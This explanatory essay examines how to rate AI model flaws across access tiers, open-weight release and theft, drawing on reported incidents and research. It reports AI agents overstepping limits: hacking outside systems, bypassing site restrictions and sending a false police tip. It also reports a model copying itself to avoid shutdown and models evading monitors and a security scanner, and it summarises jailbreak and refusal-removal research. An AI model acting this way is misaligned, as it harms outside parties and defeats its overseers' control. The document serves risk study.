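### Two models in the same test

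After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure the disposition. The test placed tempting but off-limits systems around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack those systems instead of doing its assigned work. OpenAI simulated the environment, instructed the model to develop exploits, and let the production safeguards observe but not intervene. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the off-limits systems in 56% of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never tried and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI cautions that these figures do not describe normal use.

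Both models faced the same tasks with the same access, so the difference must come from the models. Knowing how many people could use Sol or Astra would not have helped predict that difference. Astra is also the more skilled hacker, so more capable models do not always have worse dispositions.

Astra's result is encouraging, but a zero in a test does not mean that the behaviour never happens. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record in 100 trials. With 10,000 agents, the same 3% would mean about 300 attempts. OpenAI had also strengthened its training after the incident and based the test on it, so Astra may do less well in situations that are less like that incident.

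OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares Astra and Sol on tasks closer to ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This improvement is much smaller than the drop from 56% to zero.

The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A developer that gives flaws in an internal model a lower severity rating because it monitors the model closely would have to check that the monitoring still works on a new model.

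### Smaller incidents at Anthropic

The Hugging Face attack grew out of an extreme test with many impossible tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers more ordinary settings. The company describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
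- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, but left the name and contact fields blank.

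Haiku 4.5 is a much weaker model than Fable or Mythos, but it needed no special skill to send a false tip, only a live connection to the form. Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This changed what the models could reach, but not who could use them.

The first item on the list also changes how an auditor should think about ordinary software. Anyone on the internet can reach a public web form with a command flaw, and so can agents whose users don't want to attack it. An agent that encounters the form during another task may use the flaw as a shortcut.

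The more serious cases happened in hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. This counts somewhat in the models' favour, since an agent told it is in a simulation has some reason to treat a real server as part of the exercise, but the intrusion was the same for the servers' owners. One incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

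In a separate case the user was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos 5 on a simulated network with the cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

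Few users could be more trustworthy or expert than the institute, so this is direct evidence against relying on vetting to prevent unauthorised action. The sample is small and the task was meant to be hard, so the 21% is not a reliable estimate of the rate among Mythos customers in general. But approved penetration testers do similar work, also with relaxed safeguards. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its hacking tests.

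### Which parts of the setting count

Someone who thinks severity should depend on the setting can accept all of this and reply that the auditor was wrong to count only users. The setting also includes the networks the model can reach, the credentials it holds, how long it works without a person checking, and who is watching. On this view, the research prototype should have had a high severity rating because it ran for a long time with few safeguards and little effective monitoring.

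This is a good reply, since severity is always judged in some setting. Network access and credentials determine how much damage an agent can do. Microsoft similarly rates a prompt injection by what the product lets the model do. Autonomy and monitoring determine how far the damage goes before someone stops it. The number of people with access doesn't directly affect the harm from a single run.

But each of these is harder to establish than it looks. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no direct internet access, and Anthropic's partner thought its tests had no internet access at all. An auditor who lowered the rating because of "no network access" would have been wrong both times. It would be safer to ask what the model could reach if one barrier failed, and to lower the rating only if a second, independent barrier stood behind the first. OpenAI has since adopted this principle, and separates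 its riskier agents from the internet with two layers of controls.

A list of the credentials a company issues to its agents can also understate what they can access. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents used logins that strangers had left exposed online. An agent that can search the internet should count as having whatever access it could find there.

Autonomy is easier to measure, and there is some evidence that it matters. OpenAI found that the longer its agents could reason about a task, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the unauthorised exchange of messages. Besides shortening the damage, a time limit might therefore prevent some of it, because an agent would have to stop before it turned to riskier methods.

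Monitoring lowers the harm only if an alert leads someone to act. The alert of 27 June was correct, and responders traced it to the right test, but the test continued. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster method, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. A setting with this kind of control deserves more credit than one where someone reads the logs the next day.

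Releasing a model to the public can also increase what it can access. When a company sells an agent to the public, customers connect it to their own email, files and accounts, and some will give it more access than a careful researcher would.

### One disposition in three settings

Suppose a model tends to look for a way around any restriction that blocks its task. A company uses it in three products and asks each for an analysis of prices in a commercial database. None of the users has a subscription.

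| | Chatbot without tools | Supervised coding agent | Unattended research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | The company's engineers | Three researchers |
| What it can reach | Nothing outside the conversation | One project's files, and outside services if an engineer approves | The internet, a shared drive and other agents |
| What it does about the restriction | Explains how to get around the paywall | Finds a colleague's access key in the project and proposes a command that uses it | Finds the key, downloads the database and saves the key on the shared drive |
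| Who can prevent the harm | The user, by ignoring the advice | The engineer, by rejecting the command | Nobody until the next morning, unless a monitor blocks it |

The third premise holds for the chatbot. The model produces only text, and a person has to decide to act on it. The more people use the chatbot, the more of them will follow its advice, so public exposure is a good guide to the total harm. Vetting would also help, since honest users would mostly pay for the subscription.

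With the coding agent, the harm depends on whether the engineer reads the command. If the engineer rejects it, the only loss is a little time. But people who approve commands all day may stop reading them, and a model with this disposition may treat a rejection as another restriction to get around, which would leave it unsupervised. OpenAI tested for this by starting a model just after its automatic reviewer had refused an action. The model could stop, look for a safer method, try something similar, or exploit a weak setting to avoid the reviewer. The last two counted as failures. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

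The research agent has the fewest users and can do the most damage in one run. By morning it has used a colleague's key without permission and copied a whole database. Other agents may also have found the key on the shared drive and used it for their own tasks. Vetting users more strictly would achieve almost nothing, because the three researchers are already trusted employees who asked for something harmless.

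These results depend on the details in the table, not on the product names. The research agent would become less dangerous than the coding agent if the company cut it off from every network and gave it only invented data. If a million people used the chatbot, the many small losses to the database's owner could add up to more than the harm from one research run. An auditor has to estimate both the harm from each run and the number of runs.

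Training the model to stop and ask when it meets a restriction would help in all three products, but training takes time. In the meantime, the company can remove stray keys from its project files and limit the research agent's network access the same day. It should start with these fixes to the research agent, which only three people can use.

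## What travels with the weights

Limiting the research agent's network access would affect only the copy that the company runs. Anyone else who got hold of the weights could run the same model, give it whatever network access and passwords they liked, and choose who could use it.

An access tier has the same weakness, which is the most serious objection to comparing it with a network boundary. The tier controls who can use the developer's service, but much of what makes a model dangerous is in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and these are stored in a file. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, with 501.3 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

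### What a copy contains

A copy of the weights contains everything the model has learned. That includes its capabilities, such as finding vulnerabilities, and its dispositions, such as looking for a way around a restriction. It also includes the refusals the developer trained into the model, although whoever holds the copy can train them out.

Classifiers, identity checks, monitoring and the developer's power to close an account are protections outside the model, so they do not travel with the weights.

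| Flaw | Can a tier contain it while only the developer has the weights? | What happens in someone else's copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in a classifier | Yes. The developer can close the affected tier or update the classifier for everyone | The gap no longer matters, because the copy has no classifier |
| Weak refusal | Mostly. Classifiers and vetting can make up for it | The holder can remove refusals, weak or strong |
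| Dangerous disposition | Only through the tasks, tools and supervision that come with the tier | It remains unless the holder trains it away |
| Dangerous capability | Yes, if vetting works and the public version's safeguards hold | The holder gets all of it |

Only people who use the developer's service can exploit a gap in its classifiers. The Amazon researchers' technique for getting past Fable 5's classifiers would have been useless to someone with Fable's weights, because they would have had no classifiers to get past.

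People who download a model also get its dispositions, probably without wanting them. In one of Reflection's simulated tests, Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish a job. Without telling anyone, it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish the work, usually after acknowledging that this was not allowed. Across three scenarios about running past an authorised stop, Beam committed clear violations in about 30% of the valid trials. All of the violations occurred in this scenario, so they must have occurred in most of its runs.

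Publishing the weights does not make such a disposition worse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave loss of control out of the risks listed in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they find no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. But publication changes who can monitor the model. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools. Someone who runs Beam on their own computers has only the monitors they install themselves.

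A model can also lose its refusals without leaving the developer's servers. Some developers let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples, and Tse and colleagues note that this training can override its safeguards. The developer can still monitor those customers and close their accounts.

### Copies of ordinary programs

Companies ship ordinary software to millions of customers, and attackers sometimes steal source code. The risk that files will get outside the company therefore doesn't, by itself, distinguish a model from the domain-lookup form.

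The difference is who gets hurt. Someone who steals the domain-lookup program and runs it has set up a website that others can break into. They can study the code and use what they learn against the original company, but only until the company repairs its own server. But a thief who takes a model that is good at hacking can use it against anybody, and the developer can't stop them by changing its own copy.

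A closer comparison is an attack tool that a security firm licenses to penetration testers. If the tool leaks, criminals can use it as effectively as the testers can. An auditor would judge how dangerous it is by what it can break into. The licence probably means that fewer people have the tool, but it doesn't make the tool weaker.

Whether people install a repair also depends on whom the flaw puts at risk. Nobody could fix every product affected by Log4Shell at once, but the people running those products wanted the repair because the flaw endangered their own servers. A business that runs an open-weight model has the same reason to install a version that better resists prompt injection. A person who downloaded the model to attack others has no such reason, and will keep the old version if the new one refuses more.

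When the flaw is a dangerous capability, the developer has no mistake to correct. A developer could try to train a model to be worse at finding vulnerabilities, but defenders want that skill, and the change would affect only new copies. Websites that host models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies.

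### Rating a model like a library

Programmers who write a shared software library cannot know where others will use it. FIRST therefore tells analysts to rate a flaw in a library for the "reasonable worst-case" use and to explain their assumptions where possible. For example, programs might well use an image-conversion library on unchecked pictures that strangers send over a network, so the analyst assumes that an attacker can reach the flaw across a network. If the library might run with normal or high privileges, the analyst assumes high. This rule remains in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide*.

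The flaw then gets a new rating for each product that uses the library. Suppose the flaw is easy to exploit without an account and gives an attacker full control. Under the version 3.1 formula, it scores 9.8 in the library itself. In a program that uses the library only on files already on the computer, it scores 8.4, because the attacker's position changes from "Network" to "Local". In a program that never calls the faulty part of the library, it scores 0.

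There is a good case for rating a model the same way, because its developer does not know every product that will use it and may offer it to a wider group next month. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a private model later but cannot undo the release of a public one. They recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after further training.

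Analysts have to expect attackers to remove a model's refusals, although another of FIRST's rules seems to count against this. Under that rule, analysts should ignore settings that deliberately make a system vulnerable, such as disabled security features, and removing refusals also makes a model vulnerable on purpose. The rule makes sense for software because owners who disable a security feature endanger their own systems, and most have good reason not to. But an attacker removes a model's refusals to endanger somebody else.

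Assuming the worst case is more reasonable when the weights are public, because somebody will certainly remove the refusals. When the weights are on the developer's servers, a hostile copy is only a possibility, and rating every private model as if thieves already had it would give the developer no credit for good security. FIRST's method allows for both situations by rating a library separately from each product that uses it. A company that can only have Mythos scan its code, without conversing with the model, is like a program that never calls the faulty part of the library. The company's rating for a conversational jailbreak could be close to zero while the model's rating stayed high.

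### Open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer give different users different levels of access. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. All four groups can obtain an openly released model. An ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove its safeguards, because a professional team can do it and publish the altered copy. The largest models are harder to misuse in this way, since running or retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

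Removing the refusals is not difficult. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, mostly further training on harmful examples. The researchers tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly the altered model answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. This condition matters because crude tampering can ruin a model. One model's share of correct answers on that test fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers made it as compliant as they could.

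Even with this condition, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Training on harmless material also raised the scores, so a business could weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Some models came with defences against tampering, most of which made little difference. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on the general test was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended version.

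The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights each, and Beam has more than 60 times as many. But Hossain and colleagues also trained two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, on 64 harmful examples. These scored 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone did not protect them.

Some attackers may not need to retrain the model. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models with automated jailbreaks. Single prompts worked 13% of the time on average, but attacks spread over a conversation worked 64% of the time, ranging from 26% to 93% across the models. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells protection against such attacks, and an AI model judged the answers, so the exact rates deserve some caution. In a hosted service, a classifier might catch many of these conversations.

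Removing a model's refusals exposes the capability it already has, but does not necessarily add much to it. OpenAI tested this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it worked on 264 practice challenges.

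The hacking results barely changed. The retrained model's slight gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on every hacking test. The original had never refused these tests, so removing refusals could not help, and most of its failures came from poor time management and tool use. Biology scores rose more, but they also stayed below o3's on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model fell short of OpenAI's "High" risk threshold in both fields.

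A model's capabilities are a much better guide to the danger of an open release than the strength of its refusals. OpenAI judged gpt-oss safe enough to publish because it was not very good at hacking, a test that a model with Astra's skills would fail.

Developers can try to keep a dangerous capability out of the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argued in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering dangerous material out of the training data produces safeguards that resist tampering. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, but note that a user can supply the missing information while using the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the result. It reports experiments that changed how an unfiltered model's weights represent what the model does, which produced the same apparent resistance using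 few resources. If that is right, filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing hacking skills, because a model can build them from ordinary programming knowledge that no developer would want to leave out.

Some developers justify an open release by comparing the model with what is already public. Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, meaning it does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models. One piece of evidence was a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model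 gave novices material help, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

Comparing each release only with the last one can hide a steady rise in risk. If each of ten successive releases were 5% more capable than the last, a change small enough to dismiss each time, the tenth would be about 63% more capable than the starting point. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend also considering absolute risk.

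### Theft

A group that stole a model's weights would get the same access that an open release gives everyone. It would need expensive hardware to run a large model, but a foreign intelligence service or a rival company could afford that. A developer that publishes a model can warn defenders the same day, but it might not know about a theft, because the thief would have every reason to keep it secret.

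Thieves would probably prefer the versions of a model with the fewest users. Wallace and colleagues built a retrained gpt-oss that complied with nearly every harmful request, and OpenAI did not publish that version's weights. Someone who stole it, or the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber, would not have to remove the refusals first.

OpenAI says it strengthened security for Astra and similar models with stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. It also monitors everything the models do internally, including their written reasoning. Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key. It gives less protection against an insider or intruder who controls a machine running the model, because that machine needs the decrypted weights.

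Monitoring the models matters here because a model might take its own weights outside the company without an attacker's help. Beam tried to copy itself, though only in a simulation, and its reasoning suggested that it did so to finish its task rather than to preserve itself. A model with that disposition could do the same outside a simulation if it had access to its own weights.

The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April used Anthropic's service, and nobody reported a loss of weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. If they had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model, and every flaw in it would have been outside the company's control from then on.

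### Imitation and rivals

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. The competitor can discard the refusals and keep the useful answers. Microsoft rates this kind of copying as critical when the original model is confidential.

Access tiers help more against imitation than against theft, because an imitator has to use the service. The developer can look for accounts that send unusual numbers of questions and restrict the model's most dangerous answers to vetted users. If classifiers block working exploits for public accounts, an imitator with such an account would see few of them.

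The evidence on how much imitation transfers is mixed. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful solutions to hacking challenges from a precursor of o3, but gpt-oss's results did not improve. However, the collection of solutions was small, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively. Reflection used distillation to combine two models, one trained for ability and the other for safety, into Beam. So distillation can transfer both skills and refusals, at least when a company owns the models it copies.

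Rivals can also develop the same capability themselves, and no tier can prevent that. In July the UK AI Security Institute published a comparison of open-weight and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

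Open-weight models were much further behind at writing exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Moonshot's model, released in July. The Decoder reported the results on a test of 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 component.

| | Average score | Vulnerabilities for which the model gained full control |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US closed models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 |
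| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 |

The Decoder's headline suggested that distillation might explain the gap. That would make sense if an imitator could collect many ordinary programming answers but few exploits. We can't tell from the scores alone how Moonshot trained the model.

The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. Members of the public get far less help with exploits from closed models, as OpenAI's August test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. An attacker who cannot get into a restricted tier might therefore get more help from a weaker model that they fully control.

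Price matters too. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) cites the UK institute's estimate that one long run on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus at advertised prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs. More attempts can partly make up for a model's lower skill, at least where failed attempts don't alert the target.

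### What a delay is worth

Supporters of access tiers can accept that capabilities spread and still argue that a delay is valuable. If only vetted defenders have a new capability for a few months, they can use it, as Anthropic's early Mythos partners did, to look for vulnerabilities and fix them before attackers catch up.

The four-month gap is nearly three times the median repair time for flaws in CISA's catalogue, so an organisation could find a flaw, test a repair and install it well before an open-weight model caught up. But organisations do not fully repair most of those flaws, and the delay does not help a hospital that never installs the repair. The Decoder reports that the UK institute has warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

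The lag between release dates is also only a rough measure of how much time defenders have. *Who Does Withholding Delay* distinguishes this lag from the time an attacker takes to switch to a substitute, and from the time before anyone uses a new attack or defence. Criminals might take months to build an operation around a new open-weight model, which would give defenders more time. But a thief or a well-funded government might not have to wait for an open release.

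The best models, which open-weight models match after a few months, are also becoming more capable. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites a British government finding about a simulated attack on a company's network. The best public models could barely begin the attack at first, but eighteen months later they completed more than half of it. Even if open-weight models stay four months behind, each new one will have a more dangerous set of skills.

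Withholding a model delays some defenders too. Hugging Face reported that commercial models refused to analyse evidence from a live attack, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It could do that because Z.ai had published the weights. A restricted tier helps only defenders the developer has already approved.

Developers can delay an open release until they have tested the model. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access through Z.ai's servers, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The partners could report flaws while Z.ai could still retrain the model for everyone. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could not fix any remaining flaws in the copies people had downloaded.

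How long an access tier can contain a flaw therefore depends on the kind of flaw. It can contain a classifier gap for as long as the weights stay private, which usually gives the developer plenty of time to fix the gap, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It can contain a weak refusal for about as long if other safeguards compensate for it. Vetting users does not contain a dangerous disposition, even while the weights are private.

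A tier can contain a dangerous capability only until somebody steals the weights or another developer publishes a model with the same capability. On the short cybersecurity tasks in the UK institute's tests, open-weight models recently lagged by four or five months. The lag is probably longer for exploits that gain full control of a browser component, since no open-weight model in the July comparison had produced one. The institute cautions that past gaps do not predict future ones. A developer that relies on a tier to contain a capability should therefore keep checking what the newest open-weight models can do, and expect the containment to last only months.

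## Four possible rules, tested on the same cases

An access tier may keep a dangerous capability restricted for only a few months, so a developer needs a way to rate flaws that still works when access changes. The developer could adopt one of four rules.

A single rating gives a flaw the same score wherever it appears, based on the harm it would do if somebody used it. The best argument for this rule is that descriptions of a setting are often wrong. OpenAI's agents were described as having no direct internet access, yet they broke into Hugging Face. A single rating is also hard to manipulate, because moving a model to a smaller group of users does not change it. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks comes close to this rule, since a small user base can never lower a score.

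A current-tier rating depends entirely on who can use the model today. It would direct a safety team to where harm is most likely now, and it would reward a developer for restricting a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, already counts vetting as a safeguard. It lets staff argue that a release is safe enough because the people with access will not use the model to cause such harm.

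A split rating keeps severity the same in every access tier and lets urgency vary, much as CISA's deadlines do for software. People deciding what to repair today can use the urgency rating to see how likely a flaw is to cause harm soon, and people deciding whether to admit more users can use the severity rating to see how bad the harm could be. Severity can still change for reasons other than access, such as a rival's release.

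A widest-release rating is based on the largest group that can reasonably be expected to get the model, as in FIRST's rule for shared software libraries. A developer cannot recall published weights, so it has to judge the flaw before releasing them. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) lists the difficulty of stopping capabilities from spreading as one of three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate. OpenAI applies a similar idea to its tests. If it plans to release a model's weights, testers should first train the model further, as an attacker would.

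### A simple model of expected harm

An invented example shows what each rule leaves out. Suppose that

Expected harm = H × (a + q × b)

H is the harm if somebody, or the model itself, uses the flaw, and a is the chance that this happens within the tier. The flaw gets out of the tier with probability q, for instance because someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and b is the chance of use once it is out. H is 100 in every case.

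| Setting | a | q | b | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 0.2 | 0 | – | 20 |
| Trusted tier | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Trusted tier, with open release certain | 0.002 | 1 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

In the middle row, use within the tier accounts for 0.2 of the 1.2 and escape for the other 1.0. With these figures, escape adds more expected harm than the tier's own users do whenever q is above 1%. If better vetting of users cut a to a tenth of its value, expected harm would fall only to 1.02, whereas halving the chance of escape would reduce it to 0.7.

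A single rating includes only H, so all three rows get 100. A current-tier rating covers H × a and leaves out five-sixths of the expected harm in the middle row. If the developer expects to publish the weights, a widest-release rating gives 20.2, which is about 17 times too high if the developer never publishes them. A split rating records H and treats everything in the brackets as urgency. It leaves nothing out as long as whoever sets the urgency considers escape as well as current users.

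The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a good estimate of q for a real tier. The formula also assumes q depends only on the tier, but it depends on the flaw too. For example, stolen weights include the model's capabilities but not the gaps in a classifier. H may also differ between people inside and outside the tier, since a vetted user who tests power grids could do more damage than a stranger.

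Adding the two chances is right only if a use inside the tier and a use outside it would each do separate harm. The formula counts at most one use of each kind, although people might use a public jailbreak thousands of times. A more careful estimate would replace a and b with expected numbers of uses, which can be greater than one. It would also show the spread of outcomes, because a regulator may reasonably worry more about a 1% chance of losing 100 than about a certain loss of 1, even though the expected harm is the same.

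### The cases

The table applies the rules to four flaws that would each cause serious harm if exploited. It assumes that a current-tier rating depends only on who has access.

| Case | Single rating | Current-tier rating | Split rating | Widest-release rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works only in a trusted tier | High | Low | High severity, moderate urgency | Low, unless the tier's version will be released more widely |
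| A dangerous disposition in an internal prototype | High | Low | High severity, immediate urgency while agents are running | Low, if no release is planned |
| A broad jailbreak of a model due for open release | High | Low until release day | High severity, repair due before release | High |
| A model moved to a wider tier after its flaws were rated | High, as before | Out of date until someone re-rates it | Same severity, shorter deadline | High, if the developer foresaw the move |

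Suppose the trusted-tier jailbreak gets a model to plan the mass destruction of data, which Anthropic prohibits at every level of access. The jailbreak works on the version for penetration testers, but the public version's classifiers block it. A low rating would be a fair guess at how often anyone will use the technique, but it would understate the potential damage because the testers already have exploits and attack tools to combine with it.

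Someone who stole the weights would not need this jailbreak, so outsiders who use it are more likely to gain access through a shared login or a careless supplier, like the one through which outsiders reached Mythos Preview. The developer could take longer to fix the flaw if it monitors the tier's accounts closely.

The internal prototype shows a weakness in the widest-release rule. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, so the rule would have ranked it last, as a current-tier rating would. The formula accounts for the danger through *a*, because the model itself can use the flaw. If long unattended runs raise *a* to 0.1 and the other figures match the trusted tier's, expected harm is 11, about nine times the trusted tier's.

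A split rating avoids the mistake only if the urgency reflects what the agents can reach and how long they run. OpenAI describes another model that took a series of steps to get around a security scanner and openly stated this purpose in its comments to the user. Each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence was not. OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions. For a disposition, immediate urgency should mean a pause like this, since retraining takes much longer.

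In the open-release case, vetted partners are testing a model six weeks before its developer publishes the weights, and one of them finds a broad jailbreak. Under a current-tier rating, the flaw is rated minor for six weeks and becomes serious on the day the developer can no longer fix every copy. A split rating could also go wrong if staff set a three-month deadline for the fix because only a few partners have access today. They have to base the deadline on the planned release date.

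Fixing the jailbreak may not be enough, though, because people who download the model can remove its refusals anyway. The rating for the capability that the jailbreak exposed matters more. If that capability goes well beyond what existing open-weight models can do, the developer has to decide whether to publish the model at all. Otherwise, H is small and the 20.2 in the table greatly overstates the harm the release would add.

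The last case is the most ordinary, since it arises whenever a developer widens access, as Anthropic did with Mythos in October. Suppose a developer rated twenty flaws when only the small group had access, then released the same version to the public. With the figures above, each flaw's expected harm would rise from 1.2 to 20. A list of current-tier ratings would still show twenty minor flaws until somebody revised it. With a split rating, staff would only have to work out new deadlines.

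They would also have to check whether each flaw still exists, because developers often add safeguards when they widen access. A widest-release rating could need the same check, and it depends on somebody having predicted the wider access, which is hard to do six months ahead.

A team that used a single rating would see four equally serious flaws and have no reason to fix one before another. If it also recorded urgency, it would pause the prototype the same day and deal with the flaws in the newly public model next. It would have six weeks before the open release, or longer if the developer postponed it. The trusted-tier jailbreak could probably wait until the more urgent work was done, unless monitoring showed someone was using it.

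### How developers set their thresholds

OpenAI's policy already assesses a model's danger separately from the conditions of its release. The Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that safeguards do not hide what it can do. Staff then write a separate report on whether the safeguards for a particular release are good enough. OpenAI notes that Anthropic's policy has a similar pair of reports.

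A model gets the same capability level in every tier, but the safeguards it needs depend on the setting. At the "High" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse for external release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal use. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. So exposure affects which safeguards OpenAI requires, until a model is so capable that developing it is itself dangerous.

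GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. At that point, the 2025 policy called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

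The threshold therefore had an effect before any customer had the model, although OpenAI itself judged when the new safeguards were sufficient. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company considered its framework outdated for models that could hack autonomously and was preparing another version at the time.

Capability thresholds are less useful for dispositions, because even a model as weak as Claude Haiku 4.5 can take unauthorised actions. OpenAI's policy partly addresses this by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards when a model rated High or Critical in one area can also carry out long tasks without human direction. A less capable model would not trigger that requirement.

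OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, adds a division by stage. According to a Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
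| Internal deployment | Everyday staff work outside those environments | Alignment training, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and by outside organisations | Alignment training, classifiers and later investigation of suspicious use |

Moving a model from research to staff use doesn't give outsiders access, but OpenAI treats it as a major change in risk because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI gives it the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public version. The company is judging this stage by what the model can reach, which is the right test for a disposition.

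OpenAI also gives three reasons for controlling research strictly. Models at that stage have not finished their safety training, they carry out large numbers of actions that nobody checks individually, and some experiments are larger than anything the public runs. One experiment set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. All three reasons would apply even if only one researcher had access.

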